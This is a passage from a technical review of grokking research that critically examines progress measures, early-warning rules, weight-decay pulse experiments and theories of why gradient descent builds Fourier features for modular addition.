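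Weight decay also changes the shape of the cosine baseline. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks with a constant pull towards the origin. The distance from the origin at first grows as √t, then levels off when the pull balances the noise. If the pull is 0.1 per cent per step, the similarity to the endpoint is about 0.999^s with s steps left, once the distance has levelled off. That is 0.5 with 693 steps left and below 0.01 with 5,000 left. In a run of 40,000 steps, alignment would therefore stay near zero for most of the run and rise sharply at the end.

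This shows that alignment needs a control, but it doesn't show that the reported measures are artefacts. The random walk is a poor model of an RFM, whose updates contain no random steps. AGOP alignment can also be high for matrices with opposite features. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) link their two inputs in opposite ways, but their alignment is 0.6 because the diagonals match. A better control for an RFM might be a run with shuffled labels, which also ends with an alignment of 1 but has no rule to learn.

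### Evidence that doesn't depend on the rise

A measure has better support if the structure it tracks can make a fresh model generalise. Random circulant features made both kernel machines and networks generalise. Transplanting parts of a trained network is a less strict test. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a transformer that had already grokked multiplication grokked addition sooner. Since multiplication networks use all the frequencies about equally and addition networks don't, it is unclear which part of the structure helped. Networks also grokked elementary arithmetic with embeddings frozen at random values, so generalisation doesn't require a sparse set of frequencies in the embedding, even if the two usually occur together.

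Ablation can show that a finished network relies on a structure, as it did for Nanda's key frequencies. But removing almost anything from a network may do some harm, so the test needs a comparison. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares removing the k strongest input frequencies with removing k random ones, in networks trained on addition modulo 31. For both learning rules in this comparison, removing the strongest frequencies reduced accuracy more at every k from 2 to 14, in every run.

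Neither kind of evidence shows that the growth of the structure during the plateau brought generalisation closer. That takes an intervention during training.

### What the causal experiments changed

Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, claimed direct causal evidence of this kind for two-layer transformers on modular addition. The measure is the share of neurons whose strongest frequency is the most common one, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the nine addition runs in the paper's first version, the measure passed 0.8 between 500 and 3,000 steps before the network grokked.

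For the causal test, Sivasankar took one run at step 1,000, when synchronisation was 0.84 and accuracy on unseen pairs was 10.6 per cent, and continued it with different amounts of weight decay. With a decay of 1, 2 and 3, the network needed another 3,000, 1,500 and 1,000 steps respectively to generalise. At 4 and 5 it also took 1,000 steps but then became unstable, and at 10 it never generalised. Sivasankar concluded that the circuit was already complete at step 1,000 and that only the memorised answers still had to decay.

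The experiment varied weight decay, not synchronisation, and all the branches started from the same checkpoint, so comparing them can't show what synchronisation does. The timings could be the same even if synchronisation had no effect and weight decay sped up generalisation in some other way. The paper's own figures also give reason to doubt that the circuit was complete. At step 1,000, the typical neuron's response to the sum still required four frequencies to describe, and this number did not fall to one until step 2,500. A version of the network without attention synchronised by step 500 but did not generalise within 15,000 steps.

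In a revised version with a new title, Sivasankar withdrew the causal claim for the same reason, and conceded that memorisation comes even earlier than synchronisation and that synchronisation predicts the time of grokking poorly. The revised argument no longer relies on the original results for addition, some of which contained numerical inconsistencies.

The original significance test was flawed. It shuffled the frequencies among the neurons and recomputed the score, but every shuffle gave the same value because the score depends only on how many neurons prefer each frequency, which shuffling doesn't change. The revision uses untrained networks as the baseline instead. For multiplication modulo 97, the 95th percentile of the score was 0.238 in untrained networks, compared with 0.023 in pure noise. Many untrained networks would therefore seem significantly synchronised if judged against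 noise.

The revision also computes the measure in the wrong basis. For multiplication, the correct basis again orders the numbers by successive powers. In 20 runs modulo 97, Sivasankar recorded when each version of the measure rose 0.2 above its untrained level and stayed there. The version with the correct order did so before the versions with natural and random orders in all 20 runs. This is good evidence that the measure detects something about the task. The result was less clear for other operations. On D₁₆, a group of rotations and reflections, the correct basis had no consistent advantage. A more lenient score with the group elements in random order still crossed its threshold before generalisation in all 19 runs that grokked, so an early rise can occur even when the basis is meaningless.

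Xu's causal claims concern the commutator defect, a measure that needs no endpoint. It is the distance between the weights produced by training on two batches of examples in one order and in the reverse order, relative to the size of the steps. Artificially raising the defect had no effect on grokking in modular arithmetic. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points outside the trajectory's main directions prevented grokking, but this restricts where the weights can go, so it tests the need for that movement more than the role of the defect. Xu reports in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) that raising the defect sped up grokking on two other tasks, by about 32 per cent when translating commands into actions and 50 per cent when tracking the depth of nested brackets. The defect's causal role, if it has one, seems to depend on the task.

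Xu's first paper also reports that the share of the defect vector's length outside the main directions was 1.000 to within numerical precision. This means little on its own, because the main directions span at most 24 of about 290,000 dimensions and a random vector would score 0.99996. In the paper's control, the main directions captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the defect as random directions did. The defect vectors were therefore less orthogonal to the main directions than chance would predict, although the abstract describes them as mostly orthogonal "even relative to random baselines".

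### Could the metric create the abruptness?

If the jump in test performance were only an effect of scoring, a hidden measure would have less to explain. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden new abilities may be a "mirage". As Mallinar and colleagues summarise the argument, accuracy is discontinuous, and the loss or another well-chosen metric may improve gradually throughout.

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, analyse a model where this does happen. It comes from earlier work by Levi and colleagues. One linear model learns to copy another by gradient descent, and an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. If L is the average loss, then

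accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. Miller and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁰. The values below follow from their formula.

| Loss | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8% | 2.5% | 8% | 25% | 68% | 99.8% |

If the loss starts at 1 and falls tenfold every thousand steps, accuracy stays below 1 per cent for 6,000 steps, then climbs from 8 to 99.8 per cent between steps 8,000 and 11,000. Test accuracy rises later than training accuracy because the training loss passes the threshold first. Nothing changes abruptly inside the model, and it has no hidden circuit.

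The argument depends on the test loss falling throughout, as it does in this model, so it doesn't apply to all cases of grokking. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the test loss rose for most of the plateau, and in RFMs it stayed flat even for the correct output alone. In another RFM run, on addition modulo 59, the test loss began to improve at around iteration 10 and accuracy jumped a few iterations later. The threshold used to score accuracy can explain that short delay, but not the ten or so iterations before the loss began to improve.

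How gradual a curve looks also depends partly on the metric the researcher chose. Rescaling the vertical axis can turn any steadily increasing curve into a straight line, as plotting 1/v instead of v does for the disjoint-PolyNet.

### A network that has just grokked is still changing

Researchers who define a measure from the endpoint must also choose which checkpoint counts as the endpoint. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) shows that this choice can matter a great deal. The audit tracks the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of directions the embedding uses. It is 1 when a single direction dominates and higher when the variation is spread more evenly.

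Truong trained networks with one hidden layer on addition and multiplication modulo 59, fixing the overall size of the weights at a different level in each set of runs. After test accuracy passed 90 per cent, the embedding's rank took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to approach its final value, about as long as the network had needed to generalise. In the sets that fully generalised, the rank at the moment of grokking was typically three to five times its final value.

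A measurement taken at the moment of grokking can also miss real differences between runs. Two neighbouring sets of addition runs had ranks of 46 and 48 when they grokked. After long training, the first was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12.

The overstatement was smaller in a one-layer transformer, at 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. The architecture also affects when the rank falls. In a transformer without layer normalisation (a step that rescales the internal vectors), 87 per cent of the fall came before grokking. Adding layer normalisation reduced this to 25 per cent. That comparison used few runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

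Training for longer doesn't always solve the problem. In some runs with low weight decay, the rank settled at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later as the weights roughly doubled in size. A researcher who stopped training when the rank first levelled off would have mistaken 22 for its final value. Truong also cites work by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy collapsed long after grokking, so a very late checkpoint may no longer generalise.

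The audit covers rank and similar measures of how spread out a representation is. It is a fairly safe inference that its findings extend to AGOP alignment, since every value on an alignment curve depends on the final matrix. Restricted loss may be less sensitive if the same few frequencies dominate at both checkpoints. Truong contrasts the late fall in rank with the early rise in synchronisation, but takes the synchronisation result from the version of Sivasankar's paper whose addition results no longer stand.

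### Controls for a progress measure

These problems suggest a set of checks. Some need only saved checkpoints, while the last requires new training runs.

- Compare the measure with its value in untrained networks of the same architecture, and with random trajectories that have the same step sizes and weight decay. Pure noise is too easy a standard.
- Compute it in runs that never generalise, including runs with shuffled labels. If it rises just as early and as far there, its rise doesn't indicate that generalisation is coming.
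- Compute a deliberately wrong version, with random frequencies or a scrambled order of the inputs, and hold it to an equivalent threshold. In one of Sivasankar's unpublished drafts, the wrong version had to reach 0.8 and the real measure only 0.5, which made the real one look better than it was.
- Fix the definition and the threshold on one set of runs and test them on another. This prevents the researcher from picking whichever quantity happened to move first.
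- Repeat the calculation with several reference checkpoints, some of them well after grokking, and report how much the curve moves.
- Check that the measure adds something to the step number, the test loss, the weight norm and the time at which the network memorised its training data.
- Change the structure itself during training, in both directions if possible, with the data, learning rate and weight decay held fixed. If strengthening it brings generalisation forward and weakening it causes a delay, while a disturbance of the same size elsewhere in the network does neither, the measure probably tracks something that matters.

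## Can any measure say when generalisation will come?

Nobody appears to have shown that a measure taken during the plateau can predict how many steps remain before a network trained in the ordinary way generalises. Nanda and colleagues concede that they cannot predict this from their own measures, because they lack "a general notion of criticality".

To forecast generalisation, a measure would need a threshold, a value at which the change takes place. The seven-number example suggests why restricted loss has none. The answer to the unseen pair becomes correct at a restricted loss of 0.26 if the interference from memorised answers keeps its full strength, but at 0.55 if the interference has dropped by 30 per cent. The filter removes the interference, so restricted loss can't show which case applies. Even with a threshold, we would need to know how fast the measure will approach it. The disjoint-PolyNet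 allows an exact forecast only because its equations give both the threshold and the rate.

Papers on early warning often merge three claims that need different evidence. A measure has lead if it moves before test performance does, which we can check afterwards from saved checkpoints. It forecasts occurrence if it separates runs that will generalise from runs that won't. Testing this requires runs of both kinds and a count of false alarms. It forecasts timing if we can use it during the plateau to estimate how many steps remain before generalisation. To test this, we have to make the forecasts before we know the outcomes, and their errors should be smaller than those of a simple guess, such as the median time in earlier runs.

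### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether a network would grok. Networks grok only under certain training settings, and finding those settings by trial and error takes many long runs, so the researchers wanted a way to abandon unpromising runs early. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on composing permutations of five objects, varying the learning rate and weight decay. The training loss tended to oscillate in runs that later generalised, so they measured how strongly it oscillated over the first 400 steps.

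Their measure, spectral energy, treats the loss curve as a signal, discards the slow downward trend and adds up the squares of what remains, so a ripple of height 0.2 has four times the energy of a ripple of height 0.1. But the paper describes the filter inconsistently. The abstract says the method measures low-frequency components, while the main text says it removes them with a low-pass filter. A low-pass filter would keep them. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which version to use.

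Notsawo and colleagues then mapped the energy in the first 400 steps and the accuracy on unseen data after 10,000 steps, each against weight decay and learning rate. The two maps look similar for several sizes of training set. But the researchers don't turn the energy into a rule with a cut-off, so there is no error rate or count of false alarms. They also say that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative, which leaves it unclear what we should expect when the energy is high.

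A more basic difficulty is that the researcher chooses the learning rate and weight decay before training begins. Networks generalised best when both were small, so someone who had already tried a few settings could make a decent forecast without looking at the loss. Testing whether the oscillations improve on that forecast would require comparing runs with the same settings but different starting weights.

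It is also hard to say what counts as a failure, because a run that hasn't generalised yet may still do so. Notsawo and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a curve to successful runs,

steps to generalise = a / r^γ + b

where r is the share of the table used for training. For addition they found γ = 7.73, a = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ and b = 1,443. If r is a percentage, as these constants seem to require, the curve gives about 5,600 steps for 30 per cent of the table and 1,500 for 50 per cent. They propose stopping any other run that has gone 1,000 steps past the curve without generalising. But one of their own example runs, with half the table, took about 7,000 steps, so this rule would have counted it as a failure.

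The curve gives a crude forecast of when generalisation will come, using only the size of the training set. An internal measure would have to predict this more accurately to be worth computing.

Notsawo and colleagues count every run that generalises as grokking, even if there is no delay, so their forecast is about whether a network generalises by step 10,000, not whether it does so after a delay. They also clipped the gradient to reduce the spikes in the loss throughout training. The networks still generalised, but later, so large spikes are probably not essential for generalisation.

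### An alarm based on the order of batches

Xu gives the best-specified warning rule, based on the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training batches affects a network. Xu trained transformers to translate commands into actions (13 runs) and to track the depth of nested brackets (16 runs), at learning rates spanning at least two orders of magnitude. The rule gives a warning when the defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum of 20. Xu had introduced this rule in earlier work on modular arithmetic and kept it unchanged, so the threshold was not tailored to these runs.

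The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 command runs that generalised. According to the run-by-run table, it also did so in all 15 bracket runs that generalised, although the count is given as 14 elsewhere in the text. The lead ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps. Each reading takes 20 gradient computations, so if the batches are as large as in training, a reading every 100 steps adds about a fifth to the run's computation.

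The alarm is much less useful for timing, as some of Xu's runs show.

| Task | Learning rate | Step of alarm | Step of generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Commands | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
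| Brackets | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |

The two command runs differed only in their random seeds. The alarm came at the same step in both, but one took four times as long as the other to generalise. In the last three bracket runs, networks with earlier alarms generalised later.

Xu nevertheless describes the window after the alarm as predictable, on the basis of a power law:

lead time = C × (step of generalisation)^α

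For the command runs, α is 1.18 and the fit explains 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the lead time. But the formula requires the step of generalisation, which is what a forecaster wants to find out. The good fit is also nearly automatic, because the lead time is the step of generalisation minus the step of the alarm, and in most runs the alarm came so early that the lead time almost equals the step of generalisation.

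We can check this by replacing Xu's alarm with one that always goes off at step 1,000, whatever the network is doing. With the same 11 generalisation times, this fixed alarm gives an exponent of 1.21 and explains 98.5 per cent of the variation (a calculation from Xu's figures). An alarm that ignores the network can therefore produce an exponent above 1, which Xu treats as a universal property of grokking. The fixed alarm would also give at least the "97 per cent" advance warning found at the slowest learning rate, where Xu's alarm came at step 3,000 and the network generalised at step 115,000.

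The lead also depends on what counts as generalising. In the main analysis, accuracy has to reach 98 per cent and stay there for three evaluations in a row. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu uses the first step at which accuracy reaches 95 per cent. For the same seeds and learning rate, this shortens the leads on the bracket task from 2,700–7,300 steps to 400–1,200. At the highest learning rate, accuracy on that task crossed 98 per cent more than 80 times. In one of those runs, it first reached 98 per cent at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but didn't hold that level until step 11,900, so the table lists a lead of 11,000 steps.

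On whether generalisation will happen at all, Xu's report of no false positives in six control runs without weight decay means only that none of the controls generalised. A false positive would be a control run in which the defect crossed the threshold, and Xu doesn't count those. There may well have been some, because the rule requires only a tenfold rise plus the fixed minimum, and Xu says that in the earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in controls that never generalised.

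Truong mentions several other detectors from 2026. Golwala proposes an early sign computed on held-out data, the ratio of the distances between examples with different answers to the distances between examples with the same answer. Golwala also finds that the weight norm consistently changes after the transition, so it can't serve as a warning. Verma proposes diagnostics that take little compute and show during training which weight-decay regime a run is in. Wang and colleagues try to separate runs that will grok from runs that won't, and report the tradeoff between false alarms and lead time as the threshold varies. Their design comes closest of the three to what is needed to claim that a run will grok. As Truong describes them, all three aim to detect or locate the transition, which is a weaker goal than forecasting how many steps remain.

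### A plateau on which the usual measures stay flat

Progress measures do not always give advance warning of generalisation. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang applied adapted versions of the best-known measures to a simple task and found that they gave almost no warning. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and has to decide whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). The training set contains 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. The network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons.

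The rule for this task is a checkerboard. If we arrange the network's outputs in a 48 × 48 grid, with positive numbers meaning "same", a perfect network gives alternating positive and negative squares. For restricted loss, Lin and Wang keep only the average output and the part that matches the checkerboard. As a small example, take a 2 × 2 grid with the outputs 3 and −1 in the first row and 0 and 2 in the second:

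1. The average is 1. Subtracting it leaves 2 and −2, then −1 and 1.
2. The checkerboard has signs + and −, then − and +. Multiplying each entry by its sign and averaging gives (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, the strength of the checkerboard.
3. The restricted outputs are therefore 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on the positive squares and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 on the negative ones.

The original network gave no definite answer for the pair with output 0, but the restricted version gets it right. Restricted loss is an a priori measure on this task because anyone can write down the checkerboard before training, although computing the loss still requires the network's outputs on all the pairs.

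Lin and Wang computed the measures for four runs with plateaus thousands of epochs long. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. They recorded both quantities every 25 epochs, so the lead is about two measurements. Excluded loss, which rose for most of the plateau in modular addition, kept falling in these runs and rose only around the transition.

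The measures modelled on those of Barak's group did no better. Weight movement levelled off early on this task. To track feature amplification, Lin and Wang took the Fourier transform of the last hidden layer and computed the share of its energy in the checkerboard pattern. That share stayed near zero during the plateau and rose at about the same time as test loss fell.

Four runs on one task can't show how often these measures fail, and how the runs were chosen may matter. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on this task and accepted only those with a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a fairly sharp rise in accuracy. Of the 177 that reached 95 per cent accuracy, 105 qualified. A network that built up the checkerboard gradually might also have improved gradually on unseen pairs, and these criteria would then have excluded it. The result is still a clear counterexample to the idea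 that restricted loss must fall long before test loss on any task with a known rule.

### Brief changes of weight decay

Lin and Wang instead disturbed the training slightly and measured how the timing of generalisation changed. Every 25 epochs along the plateau, they copied the complete state of the run, including the optimiser's running averages, and started ten branches from it. In each branch they raised or lowered the weight decay by between 0.05 and 0.25 for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. They call this temporary change a pulse. The response is the epoch at which the branch reaches a given test accuracy, minus the epoch at which the original run reaches it, so a negative response means earlier generalisation.

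The pulses are large enough to matter. At a learning rate of 0.001, the largest increase would shrink every weight by an extra 12 per cent over the 500 epochs if the gradients did not offset this. Lin and Wang used the same pulses for all three tasks.

| Task | Usual weight decay | Runs | How they chose the runs | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | 5.0 | 30 | The first 30 of 105 that qualified, out of 1,000 | 81,190 |
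| Sparse parity (n = 50, k = 3) | 1.5 | 24 | All that qualified, out of 508 | 89,750 |
| Addition modulo 67 | 2.0 | 16 | No selection | 68,320 |

There were 70 original runs and 239,260 branches. Early in the plateau, the size and even the direction of the response had no stable relation to the size of the pulse. Later, pulses that added more weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and pulses that removed more delayed it further.

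Lin and Wang measure the ordering by computing how well a straight line fits the responses to five doses. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Extra weight decay | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | R² | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pulse: shift in epochs | −200 | +50 | −120 | +300 | −40 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Late pulse: shift in epochs | −60 | −110 | −170 | −230 | −280 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

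With only five points, a straight-line fit has an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.25 even when the responses are shuffled at random. The corrected score is therefore (R² − 0.25)/0.75, which averages 0 for shuffled responses and is 1 for a perfect line.

In the parity-matching run that Lin and Wang describe most fully, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy at epoch 9,625. The responses became ordered between about epochs 5,000 and 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. This was roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. Across the 30 parity-matching runs, the average score rose during the plateau and came close to 1 near the plateau's end. The other two tasks changed in the same way on different timescales.

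The weight norm doesn't explain the change. In the parity-matching runs, it stayed within about 4 per cent of its value at the start of the plateau for most of the plateau. Its small movements were almost uncorrelated with changes in the score, with a median correlation of −0.03.

### From choosing a solution to setting the pace

Lin and Wang also tested whether a pulse changes which solution the network reaches. They took the weights of a branch and of the original run, each when it first reached 95 per cent, and measured the test loss at 51 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. If the loss rises well above its values at the two ends, there is a barrier, meaning that no straight path of low loss connects the two solutions. The barriers were often high for early pulses and fell towards zero for later ones, but the later pulses still shifted the timing in order of dose.

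Lin and Wang think that early in the plateau a small disturbance can send the network towards a different solution, whereas later it mostly changes how quickly the network reaches the same one. They compare this to a ball rolling down a narrowing valley. A rival explanation is that branches from late pulses have less time to drift away. To test this, they compared pulses only 500 epochs apart in three runs. Branches from the earlier pulses visibly departed from the original run's direction of movement, while those from the later pulses largely followed it for thousands of epochs. This makes the rival explanation less likely, though the comparison uses a two-dimensional projection of a very high-dimensional path.

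The two changes don't always happen together. In modular addition, the barriers were low well before the responses became ordered. In another modular addition experiment, Lin and Wang replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights and briefly changed its strength. As before, increasing the penalty while test performance was still poor brought generalisation forward, but the responses became clearly ordered by dose only close to the onset of generalisation. The ordering therefore gives more warning in some set-ups than in others.

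### Why the pulses are not a forecast

The pulses reveal a change in how training responds to disturbance while test accuracy shows no sign of it and, on parity matching, the usual measures show none either. This is good evidence that the change comes before generalisation, but it is no evidence about whether a run will generalise at all, because all 70 original runs did and Lin and Wang did not apply the method to runs that fail. The linearity score also leaves out any starting point where one of the five branches failed to reach 90 per cent by epoch 40,000.

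Lin and Wang's method is hard to use for predicting when a run will generalise, because calculating a single response requires knowing when both the branch and the original run generalised. The position of a pulse within the plateau, which they use to average over runs, also depends on when the original run later reached 60 per cent. They don't test whether runs whose responses become ordered sooner also generalise sooner, which would be a natural first step towards a forecast.

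This also takes a great deal of computation. The parity-matching run described above needed 3,310 branches. Even if each had stopped as soon as it generalised, at about the same time as the original run, the branches would have taken around 17 million epochs in total, about 1,800 times the length of the original run.

Lin and Wang use the whole training set at every step, so there are no random batches, and the state saved during the plateau determines when the network will generalise, apart from numerical error. But so far the only reliable way to find that time is to train a copy until it generalises, which takes as long as waiting for the original to do so. Theoretical formulas for the delay may be a shortcut, and they depend on what regularisation does once the network has fitted the training data.

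## Why would gradient descent build Fourier features for modular addition?

A formula for the delay would have to describe what training does to the weights while test accuracy stands still. For modular addition, the most developed theory explains why gradient descent produces waves at all, and why each neuron settles on one frequency. To justify a measure such as restricted loss, a proof would have to meet four conditions:

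- It concerns the measure itself, not only the weights that go into it.
- It follows the path that training takes from ordinary random starting weights, with the optimiser and weight decay of the experiment.
- It shows improvement before test accuracy moves.
- It holds for a network that sees only part of the addition table.

### What the best networks look like

The earliest results describe good solutions but don't explain how training reaches them. *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives weights made of cosine waves that solve the task.

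Suppose a neuron adds cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), where w is 2π/p times a frequency and φ shifts the wave, and then squares the sum. The square contains cos(w(a+b) + 2φ), with twice the original shift. If the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), the product of the two contains

½ cos(w(a+b−c))

which is largest at the right answer. Most of the other terms depend on φ, so they cancel across many neurons whose shifts are spread evenly round the circle. Two of them don't cancel. The squares of the separate waves leave ¼cos(w(2a−c)) and ¼cos(w(2b−c)), which favour the wrong answers 2a and 2b.

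*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up these terms over all frequencies. In an evenly balanced network, the logit for c is proportional to −1, plus p/2 if c is the right answer, plus p/4 if c equals 2a and another p/4 if c equals 2b. For p = 23 and two different inputs, this sum is 10.5 for the right answer, 4.75 each for 2a and 2b, and −1 for every other answer. Scaling up the weights then brings the probability of the right answer arbitrarily close to 1.

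ReLU networks can use waves too. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the phases are random, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the hidden layer gets wider, whatever frequencies the neurons use. But for p = 113, a calculation from the paper's formula shows that the bound is uninformative until the layer has about nine billion neurons.

In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which network has the largest margin, meaning the lead of the correct answer's logit over the others, for a given weight size. The weight size has to be fixed because any network can enlarge its margin by scaling up its weights. For networks with one hidden layer and quadratic activations, they showed that each neuron in the largest-margin network uses a single frequency and that the neurons together use all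 of them. As noted by He and colleagues, this result relies on a non-standard measure of weight size, which sums the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas weight decay corresponds to a penalty on squares.

Using every frequency also gave the lowest loss in a simple comparison. He and colleagues built networks by hand for p = 23, each with 128 neurons of the same strength. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues used only three to five of the 56 possible frequencies. This doesn't contradict the optimality results, because the transformers have a different architecture, but those results don't explain the small set of key frequencies that restricted loss depends on.

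Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Do You Grok?* that while a network still behaves like a kernel machine with fixed features, it can't generalise unless it has seen a constant fraction of the addition table. They also show that a two-layer quadratic network can generalise from a smaller fraction if it fits its training data with small enough weights. This helps to explain why a network has to learn features before it generalises, but the second result applies only to a network that has already fitted the data with small enough weights.

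None of this shows that training moves steadily toward Fourier features. Training could settle on a different solution that also fits the training data, or it could find the right features in one step, as in Barak and colleagues' theorem on sparse parity. A measure could also get worse before it gets better, as happens in one case of the equations for a single neuron.

### The growth of a wave inside one neuron

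He and colleagues follow the weights during training. Their network has one hidden layer with a quadratic activation and no trained embedding, so each neuron has one input weight for every number from 0 to p − 1 and one output weight for every answer. Both lists are sums of waves. For a given frequency, four numbers describe a neuron:

- α and φ, the size and phase of its input wave
- β and ψ, the size and phase of its output wave

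The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ is zero when the output wave has exactly the doubled phase that the solution requires.

When all the weights are tiny, the logits are close to zero and the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. This simplifies the gradient a great deal. Lowering the loss is then almost the same as raising the average lead of the correct logit over the mean of all the logits, which links the early path to Morwani and colleagues' margin. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the four numbers obey

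α′ = 2p · αβ · cos D

β′ = p · α² · cos D

φ′ = −2p · β · sin D

ψ′ = p · (α²/β) · sin D

The last two equations give the rate at which the misalignment changes:

D′ = 2φ′ − ψ′ = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

He et al. print a minus sign between 4β and α²/β, but their equations for the two phases give a plus, as does the conservation law they state later. With their starting values, D moves towards zero with either sign, so their qualitative conclusion holds, but the speed differs.

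The equations describe a feedback loop. The sizes grow only when cos D is positive, and they grow fastest when D is zero. Larger sizes make D shrink faster. A misalignment of exactly 180 degrees is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable, and random starting weights almost never hit it.

If α and β both start at a small value κ, then α² − 2β² and α²β sin D stay constant during training. Because the second is constant, the wave has to grow as its misalignment shrinks, but β only has to increase by a factor of about 1.8 for sin D to fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The two layers can therefore align while all the weights are still tiny. He and colleagues prove a general version of this.

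After alignment, α approaches √2 times β, and the equation for the output wave becomes β′ = 2pβ². The relevant weights of the disjoint-PolyNet for k = 3 follow the same law. He and colleagues call the output wave's growth exponential, but it is faster than that, because the relative growth rate, β′/β = 2pβ, increases with β.

A wave that starts more than 90 degrees out of phase shrinks before it grows. If it starts 150 degrees out, its size, α, first falls to about 75 per cent of its starting value. A researcher tracking α would see it move away from its final value for a while, even though it eventually reaches that value under the equations.

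### Why one frequency wins

While the weights are tiny, frequencies in the same neuron don't affect one another. Each follows its own copy of the same equations, and the first to grow rapidly comes to dominate the neuron. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting values determine which frequency dominates.

The table compares the growth of five frequencies that start at the same size κ. The figures are calculated from the equations above, with the plus sign. Time is in units of 1/(pκ), and the last two columns give the size of the output wave relative to its starting size.

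| Starting misalignment | Time at which the wave would become infinite | Size when the leader has grown 10-fold | Size when the leader has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.64 | 10 | 100 |
| 60° | 0.68 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 90° | 0.75 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 120° | 0.90 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 150° | 1.23 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The first two frequencies take off at times only about 6 per cent apart, but the first ends up far ahead because the growth is explosive. The weights don't become infinite in a real network, where these equations stop applying once the logits are large enough to change the probabilities.

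He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment eventually dominates, under mild conditions and with high probability. Ordinary starting weights give the frequencies different sizes, so misalignment alone doesn't determine which one dominates. Take-off time is inversely proportional to starting size, so a frequency misaligned by 90 degrees that starts 25 per cent larger would take off at 0.60 and beat the one misaligned by 30 degrees.

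Near ties are a more serious problem for the equal-size case. With 56 frequencies and evenly spread misalignments, the two best-aligned frequencies would typically start with misalignments of about 3 and 6 degrees. Their take-off times would differ by less than 0.1%, so the first would have to grow roughly 10,000-fold before it was ten times as large as the second. The equations would hold that long only if the starting weights were extremely small. Differences in starting size probably make one frequency dominant much sooner in most cases.

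The main theorems about alignment assume an even simpler starting point, in which each neuron contains only one frequency. They also assume a quadratic activation, training on every pair in the table, and no weight decay. The quadratic activation makes the algebra possible, but He and colleagues found that it often makes training unstable, because a few well-aligned neurons grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. They used ReLU instead in most of their experiments.

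One experiment suggests the quadratic case is still informative. After training a ReLU network with p = 23, He and colleagues replaced its activation without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing, with a linear or cubic function. The solution evidently depends on the activation having a component that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which both ReLU and the square have.

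For ReLU itself, they prove a result about a single gradient step on a neuron that already has one frequency. The gradient also has components at multiples of that frequency, and the component at the r-th multiple is smaller by a factor of order r². The proposition allows only odd multiples in the output weights, but in their experiment the output weights also picked up twice the original frequency. The general picture of one dominant frequency with small additional ones seems right, but the details need correcting.

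### Deriving the waves from the addition table

Wang and colleagues object that the analysis by He and colleagues presupposes that Fourier waves are the right components to examine. The objection matters for progress measures because deriving the components from the data could supply an a priori measure. It doesn't weaken the earlier theorems, since any weights can be written as sums of waves.

Wang and colleagues start their argument with the training distribution. Each neuron has weights u on the first number, v on the second number and w on the answer. When the weights are small, one can expand the gradient into terms that depend on simple statistics of the data, which they call probability signatures. One signature is the probability of each answer given the first number.

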